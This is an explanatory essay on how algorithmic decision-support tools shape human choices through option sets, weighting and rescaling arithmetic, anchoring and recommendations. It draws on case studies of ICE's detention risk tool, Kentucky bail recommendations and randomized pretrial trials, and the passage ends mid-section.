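# How AI decision-support tools frame tradeoffs and option sets

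## How a decision-support tool shapes a choice

AI decision-support tools are programs that predict outcomes, list options, rank them or recommend one, while a person makes the final choice. That person, the decision-maker, may be a judge setting bail, an officer deciding whether to release a detainee, a doctor choosing a drug, or the patient who has to take it. The simplest tools are scores that add up points for a few facts from a form, such as a defendant's age and number of missed court dates. Others use statistical models that find patterns in thousands of past cases. The most recent kind is the chat assistant, which lets a person describe the problem and get an answer in ordinary words.

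A decision-support tool can affect a choice before it recommends anything, or without recommending anything at all. Most research on these tools assumes that the program produces an answer and the person accepts or ignores it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that this leaves out a good deal. They had 25 physicians think aloud while using tools designed for the study to help treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tools combined eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. Some kinds helped physicians resolve a contradiction in the case, and others prompted them to consider an alternative treatment.

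### One choice, stage by stage

Suppose a patient with a painful knee goes to a clinic that uses an AI decision-support tool. The patient will decide what to do, with a doctor's help.

A decision starts with someone posing a question, and the wording affects both the range of answers and which criteria seem to matter. "Should this patient have surgery?" has two answers, while "How can this patient walk to work again?" has many. People are also often unsure of their criteria until they see concrete options. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Stec and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this early stage. The user describes a decision, a language model generates eight options, and the user cuts them to three. The model then infers up to six criteria that might explain the cut, which the user can rank, redefine or delete before the next round. Eleven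 people tried the tool on important decisions of their own. Some who had started with two courses of action found options in between that they had not considered. The pilot was small and had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

The option set is the set of actions a tool presents to the decision-maker. For a knee problem, it might be surgery, injections, exercise and waiting. If the clinic's software leaves out exercise, the patient can still ask about it, but only if they think of it themselves.

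Next the tool predicts what would follow from each option, such as a 70 percent chance of walking without pain a year after surgery. The prediction alone does not settle what to do. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) splits a decision problem into an uncertain state of the world, information about that state, a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule that gives the value of each action in each state. Its example is a traveler deciding whether to book a flight that may run late. A model can estimate the chance of a delay, but whether to book also depends on how bad a delay would be for the traveler, which the forecast does not include.

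A tradeoff is a choice in which getting more of one valued thing means accepting less of another, as when a patient considers surgery that would improve mobility but cause a month of pain. A weight is how much one value counts relative to another when someone compares the options. The weights may come from the patient, from a designer who fixed them years earlier, or from a chat assistant that infers them from what the patient types.

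*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes an assistant of this last kind, developed at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. It turns a manager's requests into the numbers that an optimization program needs. Asked to balance cost and delivery time equally, it gives each a weight of 50 percent. Other mistakes are easier to see. In a trial on one city's past orders, a user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. The assistant gave delay a weight of 0.8, kept 0.8 when the user insisted, then tried 0.9. It put delay strictly first only after the user named the technical method for doing so. In this case the correction didn't reduce the delay, which stayed at 285 minutes. Ceyhan's remedy is to display the weights so that users can correct them, which helps users who know what a weight does.

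The tool then shows the results on a screen, where one option has to come first and every outcome needs a description. Finally, the tool may recommend one option. Unlike a prediction, a recommendation requires a rule for scoring the options, so the people who program the tool have to decide, at least roughly, how much pain a given gain in mobility is worth. The patient can follow the recommendation or override it.

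### Anchoring, automation bias and framing

Psychologists have names for three ways in which the later stages can sway a person.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgment. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues in which legal professionals threw two dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences shifted toward the result of the throw. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. In an experiment with 289 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found that anchoring was stronger when people saw a number before the background facts than when they saw it afterward. Estimates from people who saw the number first lay, on average, about half of the way from that number to the true value, compared with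 about two thirds for those who read the facts first.

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. A pathologist might correctly judge that tumor cells make up less than a quarter of a tissue sample, then see a mistaken AI estimate and change the answer to more than a quarter. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted such reversals among 28 pathology experts, who judged 20 images alone and again two weeks later with an AI estimate. In 38 of the 560 aided judgments, or 7 percent, an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one in line with a mistaken AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert corrected a wrong first answer in line with a correct AI estimate. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes in both directions may reflect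 ordinary variation between sessions.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 of 100 die. If more patients agree to the operation when told how many survive, the wording caused the difference.

The three differ in whether they depend on wrong or missing information. A framing effect can occur when all the information is true, as in the surgeon's two sentences. Automation bias can occur only when a machine is wrong or silent and better evidence is available. Anchoring can come from any starting value, whether right, wrong or meaningless, even a number from a throw of the dice.

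The same AI estimate can act as an anchor and set off automation bias, and Rosbach and colleagues measured both. In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. The AI's strong influence weakened but persisted when its advice was poor. Being influenced this way is not necessarily a mistake, because it is sensible to average one's own estimate with that of a good independent adviser. When the experts had no time limit, their average error fell with the AI's help from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

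Claims that people make biased decisions with AI tools deserve some suspicion. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that reported flaws in how people make AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 had at least one version of the experiment that gave participants enough information to work out the best answer. If participants don't know how the researchers will score them, a "wrong" choice may only mean that they had a different aim.

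### A compromise that no weights can reach

None of this psychology is needed for a tool to shape a choice. The arithmetic can do it before anyone looks at the screen.

The commonest way to combine criteria is the weighted sum: multiply an option's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight, and add up the results. Suppose the clinic's tool scores three treatment plans from 0 to 10, first on effectiveness and then on comfort. An aggressive plan gets (10, 0), a gentle one (0, 10) and a compromise (4, 4). Let w be the weight on effectiveness, somewhere between 0 and 1, so that comfort gets the rest, 1 − w. The totals are:

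- aggressive plan: 10w
- gentle plan: 10(1 − w)
- compromise: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

One of the weights, w or 1 − w, is always at least one half, so one of the two extreme plans always totals 5 or more. The compromise always totals 4, so it never ranks first. If a patient moved a slider from "only comfort matters" to "only effectiveness matters", the top-ranked plan would switch from the gentle one to the aggressive one at the midpoint.

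Yet the compromise plan is more comfortable than the aggressive plan and more effective than the gentle one. An option is "dominated" if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so the compromise is "undominated". A patient who could tolerate neither constant pain nor a useless treatment would have good reason to pick it.

On a graph of the plans, a straight line between the two extremes passes through (5, 5), and the compromise sits below that line. A weighted sum in effect slides a ruler in from the top right corner and picks the first plan it touches. The weights set only the ruler's angle, and at every angle it touches one of the extremes before the compromise. Had the compromise scored (6, 6), it would have been above the line and won for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets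 out the standard mathematical result that a weighted sum with positive weights always picks an undominated option, but in many applications there are undominated options that no weights will pick. Ceyhan calls these options unsupported. Just Eat Takeaway's own dispatch software accepts only weights or a strict order of priorities, so an assistant working through it cannot request an unsupported compromise, however well it understands the manager.

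A weighted sum relies on a hidden assumption about the patient, which is that extra effectiveness can make up for any loss of comfort at a constant rate, even down to no comfort at all. A patient who disagrees cannot express this by adjusting the weights. Other rules rely on other assumptions. Ranking plans by their worse score puts the compromise first, because its worse score is 4 and the other two plans' worse scores are 0. Requiring a comfort score of at least 3 and then choosing the most effective remaining plan also puts the compromise first. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, makes the general point that the rule for combining scores is not neutral, because it determines which strengths can make up for which weaknesses.

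A tool can avoid this problem by skipping the weights, listing every undominated plan and letting the patient choose. All three plans then appear, including the compromise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this the decision support scenario. The program returns a set of solutions, and users make the tradeoff implicitly by inspecting the set and picking one.

Showing every option works well for three plans. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the final selection may be fairly straightforward if the set is small enough to show in full, but often it isn't. In one group of Ceyhan's test problems, with only three criteria, there were nearly 5,000 undominated options on average. A tool has to shorten a list that long, and it can drop the best option in the process. On those problems, the chat assistant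 showed a simulated user about six options per session, and the user ended with the best available one in 1 run out of 30. When the simulated user was instructed to continue for at least 15 rounds, it did so in 9 runs out of 30. The options it settled for in the shorter sessions were usually good, falling short of the best by an average of about 4 percent of the gap between best and worst. Still, a patient who sees six options out of thousands depends heavily on how the tool picked them.

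### A losing plan that picks the winner

Criteria come in different units, such as euros and minutes, so a tool has to put them on a common scale before adding them up. A popular method, min–max rescaling, gives the worst listed option on each criterion a 0 and the best a 1.

Consider two plans, A = (9, 3) and B = (6, 5), again with effectiveness first and comfort second. Each criterion is rescaled, and the two results are averaged with equal weights. When only A and B are on the list, they tie because each is best on one criterion and worst on the other.

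| Third plan | A rescaled | A's average | B rescaled | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (0, 1) | 0.50 | tie |
| (0, 4) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (0.67, 1) | 0.83 | B |
| (6, 0) | (1, 0.6) | 0.80 | (0, 1) | 0.50 | A |

Nobody would choose either third plan, because B is more effective and more comfortable than (0, 4), and it is as effective as (6, 0) and far more comfortable. Yet the choice of third plan determines how the other two rank.

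This happens because the third plan stretches one of the scales. A leads B by 3 points of effectiveness, and B leads A by 2 points of comfort. Listing (0, 4) stretches the effectiveness scale from 3 points to 9, so A's lead shrinks to a third of the scale while B's lead still fills the comfort scale. Listing (6, 0) instead stretches the comfort scale from 2 points to 5, so B's lead shrinks. A point of comfort on the original scale counts 4.5 times as much as a point of effectiveness with the first list and 0.6 times as much with the second. The patient would see "50/50" both times. The meaning of "equal weights" depends on the range of each scale, which here depends on what other plans are listed.

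Specialists call it rank reversal when a seemingly irrelevant change to the list of options changes how a tool ranks them. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who found it in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that derives rankings from comparisons between pairs. Edalatpanah produced it in an invented example that ranked eight suppliers on five criteria. Adding a ninth supplier, worse than all the others on every criterion, made three pairs of the original eight swap places under the paper's own scoring rule, but the top supplier stayed first.

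It also appears in Ceyhan's worked example of a chat session, where the program chooses among 14 delivery plans. With equal weights, it selects one that costs €9,000 and has an average delivery time of 36 minutes. One of the other plans is pointless because it costs €5,000 and takes 50 minutes, while another costs the same and takes 49. Deleting the pointless plan lowers the slowest time on the scale from 50 minutes to 49, and the same calculation then selects a plan that costs €14,000 and takes 35 minutes.

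How often this matters in practice is less clear. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, reran 27 worked examples from 20 published ranking methods. When they made the losing options somewhat worse, the top choice stayed the same in 26 of the 27. When they compared the options two at a time and rebuilt the ranking from the results, 13 failed to reproduce the original order. The top choice therefore seems more stable than the order below it. But the inventors had picked these examples to show off their methods, and the changes to the losing options were mild. The main concern is close contests, like the one between A and B.

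Researchers also dispute whether rank reversal is a fault. Saaty and Vargas responded to the early findings by arguing that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. Figueira and Roy, whose position Cabral and colleagues summarize, add that decision aids do not uncover a pre-existing true ranking, so an unstable ranking does not discredit a method. These arguments have some merit, since a list can teach a person what is possible, but they are a poor defense of the clinic's tool. A, B and the patient's wishes stayed the same between the rows of the table, and the patient learned nothing from the third plan. The exchange rate between comfort and effectiveness changed, and the tool did not show the change.

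Removing dominated plans before rescaling would eliminate both of the third plans above, but other plans could still change the ranking. The plans (0, 6) and (10, 0) are both undominated alongside A and B, yet B leads A when (0, 6) is on the list, and A leads B when (10, 0) is. Edalatpanah proves that if the ends of each scale are fixed in advance, adding or removing other options leaves every score unchanged. If both scales run from 0 to 10, A beats B by 0.60 to 0.55 whatever else is on the list. But someone still has to choose the ends, and that choice can change the result. If comfort runs from 0 to 5 instead, B wins by 0.80 to 0.75. Fixing the scale keeps the value judgment in the tool, but a doctor or patient could find it there and object.

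The eight cases that follow test how much a tool's list, scores, wording and recommendations change what people choose when they can still override it. They also test whether a person with formal authority (the recognized right to decide) still has real authority (effective control over the decision) once someone else has framed the choice.

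## Removing the release recommendation from the US immigration detention tool

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, it must decide whether to detain them while their case is pending. The law requires detention for some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. ICE may detain the rest, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without bond. Since 2013, officers across the country have used a decision-support tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help make this choice. On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release. Releases fell by about half, even though the law hadn't changed and officers could still release people.

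### A tool meant to limit detention

The tool began as a reform. A 2009 official review of immigration detention had recommended using risk assessment to reserve detention for dangerous people. Koulish (2017), in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, notes that ICE adapted the idea from criminal courts, where similar tools had reduced the number of people jailed before trial. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) describe the tool as a deliberate nudge. The Obama administration expected ICE officers to lean toward detention, and hoped that a scored recommendation would move them toward release while leaving them free to disagree.

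Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the scoring rules after years of records requests and a lawsuit, and published them in *Manipulating Risk*. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness. The software then checks whether the law makes detention mandatory. It adds up points for danger to the public, based mostly on criminal records. It separately adds up points for flight risk (the chance that the person will disappear), based mostly on an interview about family, housing and similar ties. It rates each total as low, medium or high.

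The two ratings together produce one of four outputs: release, detain but allow release on bond, detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. The officer agrees with the output or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

The tool rated danger and flight risk at three levels each, making nine combinations. The first version recommended bond for five of them and did not recommend detention without bond for any unless the law required it. From January 2014, the tool recommended detention without bond for two combinations. From February 2015, it did so for five and no longer recommended bond for anyone. Only people rated low on both scales were still recommended for release.

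The 2015 version also changed how the tool scored flight risk. Entering the country without authorization after January 1, 2014, now added 14 points, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. Having a lawyer or a work permit no longer lowered the score. Evans and Koulish argue that the ratings had come to measure the administration's enforcement priorities, which singled out recent arrivals, rather than the chance that someone would flee.

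ICE's New York office then detained a much larger share of people without bond. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, Hausman (2020) analyzed the agency's own records for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the office. The office detained 60 percent of people without bond in 2014 and 92 percent in 2015. It set bond 559 times in 2014, 45 times in 2015 and once in 2016. Nobody has isolated how much of the change the software caused, because enforcement priorities changed at the same time and the office handled only half as many cases in 2015 as in 2014.

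Officers also influenced the tool. Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million assessments made between 2012 and 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the scoring rules. Officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, and ICE kept editing the rules to reduce the objections. According to a government review that VICE reported, officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6 percent after changes in 2014. A low override rate may therefore mean either that officers defer to the software or that ICE has rewritten it to agree with them.

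### The change of June 5, 2017

When reporters asked, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it had removed the release recommendation so that ICE's procedures would align with an executive order by President Trump calling for an end to "catch and release". ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the department's statement.

The same update made the tool refer about two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. It began recommending detention in more than nine of ten cases.

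Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect using regression discontinuity in time, which here meant looking for a sudden break in release rates on June 5, the day the tool was updated. Comparing 2016 with 2018 would not have isolated the effect, because a new president had taken office and ICE was arresting different people. But people arrested in late May and mid-June should be much alike, and political pressure that builds over months should change release rates gradually. If releases drop abruptly on the day of the update, the update is the most likely cause, provided that nothing else important changed at the same moment.

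They did drop abruptly. Releases, with or without bond, went from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

Before the update, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations, so they were clearly willing to disagree with it, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. After the update, the tool recommended detention for many people whom it would earlier have recommended for release or referred to a supervisor. Officers judging each case for themselves would have had to override the tool far more often to keep releasing the same kinds of people. They overrode it only slightly more often, and Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases that officers did order.

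The cut in referrals is probably a large part of why withdrawing a recommendation that officers usually rejected could halve releases. Koulish reports that in its first year and a half the tool recommended release in under 1 percent of cases nationally. Referrals to supervisors were far more common, and they left a real chance of release. In a sample from ICE's Baltimore office in spring 2013, supervisors detained 57 percent of the people referred to them. If release recommendations were still rare in 2017, many of the lost releases must have come from cases that would once have reached a supervisor with no recommendation but now arrived marked "detain".

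Hausman's design cannot separate these effects, because they began on the same day. It also cannot separate the new recommendations from changes in the flight-risk scores. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs in the New York lawsuit say the update also rated longstanding residents as high risks. Some officers may therefore have been responding to a worse score rather than to the missing recommendation. The halving is best read as the effect of the whole update.

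The result may also not carry over to more independent decision-makers. Unlike judges, ICE officers answer to supervisors who review their decisions. Hausman cites one study in which judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no court where judges almost never override a recommendation to detain. Still, the result agrees with Albright's finding that judges setting bail respond strongly when a tool's recommendations change. ICE's data contain no demographic information, so Hausman could not check whether the update affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

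### "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers"

ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke gave that response when VICE asked about the update in 2018, and ICE later made the same argument in court. The argument is correct about formal authority, since the tool never had the power to detain anyone and release remained a lawful choice for everyone whose detention was not mandatory.

Hausman's declaration provides evidence of how officers used that authority in New York. The table covers people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk, who had the strongest case for release. The two rows split at June 5, 2017, combine the declaration's yearly figures with its totals for the periods before and after the update.

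| Period | People rated low-risk | Tool recommended release | Released without bond | Given bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 (41%) | 23 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 (54%) | 36 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 (23%) | 1 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 (42%) | 0 |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 (20%) | 1 |
| June 6, 2017, to September 2019 | 322 | 0 | 9 (3%) | 3 |

In 2013 the office released more of these people than the tool recommended, so it could evidently override a recommendation to detain.

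Releases fell before the June 2017 update, so the software change can't explain the whole decline. As the fifth row shows, in the first five months of 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 of 155 low-risk people, and the office released 31. The share released had already halved since 2016. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that the override rate for people rated a low danger to the public rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May. They conclude that the June update formalized a policy that officers had already begun to apply.

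But the update did coincide with a further fall, from 20 percent to 3 percent. Yet the tool did not recommend detention for most of these people afterward. In 2018 and the first nine months of 2019, it referred 206 of 233 low-risk people to a supervisor without a recommendation. The office detained 225 of the 233 without bond. In 2013, Baltimore's supervisors had been far more willing to release the people referred to them, though that was a different office under a different president.

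One likely reason is that the update changed which choice required justification. Before the update, a supervisor who wanted to detain a low-risk person had to reject the tool's recommendation and enter an explanation. Afterward, the supervisor could detain the same person without contradicting the tool. For the many other people whom the tool now marked "detain", anyone who wanted to release them had to justify it. Officers could still release people, but the tool no longer suggested it, and the office was already becoming less inclined to do so.

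ICE is right that people made these decisions, and the New York figures show that officers disagreed with the tool in many cases. But the figures don't show that officers weighed each case, as the law required and as ICE said they did. A manager who wants more detention can give orders or change the software, and outsiders are less likely to notice a change to the software. In 2017, ICE's officers seem to have felt both kinds of pressure.

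### The New York lawsuits

People outside ICE took some time to notice the change. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records about the tool in July 2018 and, by its own account, sued in December after getting almost no response. An NYCLU lawyer told The Intercept that ICE did not show detainees their risk ratings or the tool's recommendation, only a form stating that it had decided to detain them. Detainees could ask an immigration judge for release, but they could wait weeks or months for a hearing.

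After getting the data, the group and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organization, filed a class action in February 2020, claiming that the New York office had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied it. Its lawyers argued that a supervisor made the final decision in every case, and that releases were rare because most of the people ICE arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges.

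Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled for the plaintiffs on March 31, 2020, and set out his reasons in *Velesaca v. Wolf* that May. ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested suddenly became more dangerous in 2017, and the evidence showed that it was arresting more people with no criminal record. ICE pointed out that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors, but Hellerstein answered that this did not explain why so many more people were detained. The ruling was preliminary, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed.

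Hellerstein relied on a fall in releases from roughly 30 percent of arrests to about 2 percent, and said there was no need to determine exactly when between 2015 and 2017 the change happened. That was reasonable for the legal question, but the date matters a great deal for determining what the software did. Most of the fall had happened by the end of 2015.

The judge barred the office from applying stricter standards for release than it had used before June 6, 2017, the day after the update. This was a modest demand, since the office had already detained 94 percent of people without bond in 2016. The plaintiffs soon returned to court, saying an ICE official had revealed that the agency was still using the tool in defiance of the order.

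The parties' 2022 settlement required officers to consider release in every covered case, record their reasoning and undergo training. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* describes the settlement as giving everyone the office arrests a right to a fair assessment. ICE maintained in the settlement that it had never had a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

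In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that ICE was breaking the agreement. By their count, the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025, *Reported*). Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the administration that removed the release recommendation. The count covers officers' decisions, not the tool's recommendations, so it doesn't establish whether the software still influenced those decisions.

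A federal judge has since ordered ICE to comply with the settlement and to work out a plan for doing so with the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The settlement provided for three years of monitoring, and the order extends that period by a day for every day ICE fails to comply.

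## Adding a recommendation to an unchanged score in Kentucky bail courts

ICE changed its risk scores and its recommendations in the same update, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered. Kentucky's bail courts offer a cleaner test. Judges there already had a risk score for people awaiting trial when the legislature added a recommendation in June 2011 without changing the score.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge can release them on a promise to return or demand money first, and people who can't pay stay in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man whose bail a judge set at $7,500 in 2018. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

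### Twelve questions and a cutoff

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studthe more than 130,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when Kentucky used one fixed scoring formula. A court employee called a pretrial officer answered twelve yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk of missing court or being rearrested, 6 to 13 meant moderate risk, and 14 to 24 meant high risk.

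A man charged with shoplifting while another case against him is pending would get 7 points for the pending case, the most for any question. If he also had a misdemeanor conviction, one missed court date and a history of drug abuse, he would get 2 points for each. A steady job and a long-standing local address would add nothing, so he would score 13, the highest moderate score. If he had no job and nobody to support him, he would get one more point and count as high risk.

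The officer then phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

The new law, House Bill 463, took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended that judges demand no money from anyone at low or moderate risk, and it required the call to include the defendant's risk level. The man with 13 points now came with a recommendation for what Albright calls lenient bail, though he would have had no recommendation with 14. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk."

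The legislature chose a cutoff of 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. The score didn't require that cutoff, and a legislature that wanted more people in jail could have used the same predictions with a cutoff of 2. About 90 percent of defendants scored below 14, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent of those cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching the judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4.

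### What changed when the score did not

When Kentucky added a recommendation to the risk level judges could already hear, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. It barely changed for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. This suggests that the recommendation did more than tell judges how risky a defendant was.

Albright also compared defendants just above and below the cutoff, who were much alike but were treated differently under the law. After June 2011, crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Some of that gap had other causes than the recommendation. Judges may have reacted to the word "high", and defendants just above the cutoff more often had felony convictions. Both possible causes also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, which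 leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Since 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40 percent.

Before the law, however, officers didn't have to mention the risk label, so some judges may have started hearing the label and the recommendation at the same time. Albright estimated how often judges already used the label by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Decisions shifted by 7.9 points at that boundary before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who heard the label always reacted to it equally, they were using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

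The remaining 20 percent could account for up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient bail for defendants near the cutoff. This is the main result of the April 2025 version. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put the increase at 50 percent, and McKay's article repeats that figure. The newer range is less certain than it looks, because it leaves out sampling error and rests on less than three months of data from before the law.

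Albright also ran a simpler and perhaps more convincing check on people accused of misdemeanors who had a score of zero, meaning no criminal record, no missed court dates and no other risk factors. Judges could see that these people were low risk without a formula, yet their chance of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Although courts demanded money bail less often after the Kentucky reform, a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This may be partly because some of the people who benefited would otherwise have paid their bail and gone home.

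### Protection from blame

Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for some mistakes. People can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Kentucky judges are elected, so they have reason to be harsh. Once the legislature has recommended release, a judge can point to the legislature if the person released commits a crime.

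In her model, a judge compares the expected losses from leniency and money bail. To use invented numbers, suppose the judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released without money bail, and counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10. Leniency then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3, so its expected loss is 1.5 and the judge chooses it. Now suppose a recommendation shifts some of the blame, reducing that loss from 10 to 6. The expected loss from leniency falls to 1.2, so the judge chooses leniency, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 20 percent.

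Anchoring draws a judge toward the first answer they hear, and would do so even if the decision stayed secret. By contrast, a judge looking for cover may have a firm opinion of their own, and the recommendation helps them only if other people know about it. Asking judges to decide before they hear the recommendation should weaken anchoring. It would do much less about blame, because a critic could still compare the decision with the recommendation afterward.

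Critics do make that comparison. Albright cites a Milwaukee defendant who committed a lethal crime after getting low bail. The district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Fear of similar criticism would give an ICE officer a reason not to release someone whom the software had marked "detain".

The Kentucky data can't prove that blame caused the rise. They are strong evidence that recommendations don't work only by informing judges, but judges may have deferred to the legislature's wishes, found it easier not to give a reason, or anchored on the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judges in competitive partisan elections, provides better evidence for blame. Judges seeking reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the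 vote, and went back to normal soon afterward. There is no obvious reason for anchoring to vary with the election calendar, but a judge worried about voters might detain more high-risk people with or without a tool.

### Unequal departures by race

The 2024 draft also compared the effects by race, an analysis the 2025 version leaves out. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores got lenient bail at about the same rate. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

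Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of who the defendant was. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed counties. That is plausible but hard to test, since those counties differ in other ways, and the pattern is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

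If every judge had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points. In this case, letting judges depart from the recommendations widened the gap.

### Two randomized trials

Kentucky replaced its formula in 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment, a score that dozens of US jurisdictions use. It rates the risks of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and each jurisdiction adds its own rule for turning the ratings into a recommendation. Researchers have tested the assessment in randomized trials, which are usually stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The first trial's results seem to contradict Albright's findings.

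In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the assessment only when the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) and found little overall effect. The judge released 705 of 943 people without cash bail when the assessment was hidden, and 705 of 948 when it was available.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) sorted slightly updated data from the same trial by what the tool recommended. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases when the judge did not see it and in 75.5 percent when the judge did. The judge became more lenient when the tool recommended leniency and harsher when it recommended cash bail, and the two shifts canceled out in the totals. Kentucky's recommendations all pointed toward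 leniency, so there was no opposite shift to offset their effect.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report how often judges followed the same assessment in a newer trial of almost 10,000 cases in four Utah counties. The table shows the share of defendants whom judges released without cash bail, calculated from both trials' published figures.

| Trial | Tool's recommendation | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
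|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | no cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County | cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah | release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah | anything else | 15% | 16% |

In Utah, seeing the assessment raised releases by about 8 percentage points among people whom the tool recommended for release, a relative increase of roughly 40 percent, close to Albright's estimate for Kentucky. Yet even with the recommendation, Utah's judges demanded cash from nearly three-quarters of these people. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that a tool has no influence. Measuring its influence requires knowing what the same judges would have done without it.

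In both trials, judges received the recommendation and the prediction together or received neither, so the trials can't separate the effects of the two. The Kentucky evidence is better for isolating the recommendation's effect, despite its weaker design.

### When judges overrule the tool

People who worry about deference usually want decision-makers to use their own judgment more, but whether that would help depends on how good that judgment is. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode a risk tool, both to release defendants and to detain them.

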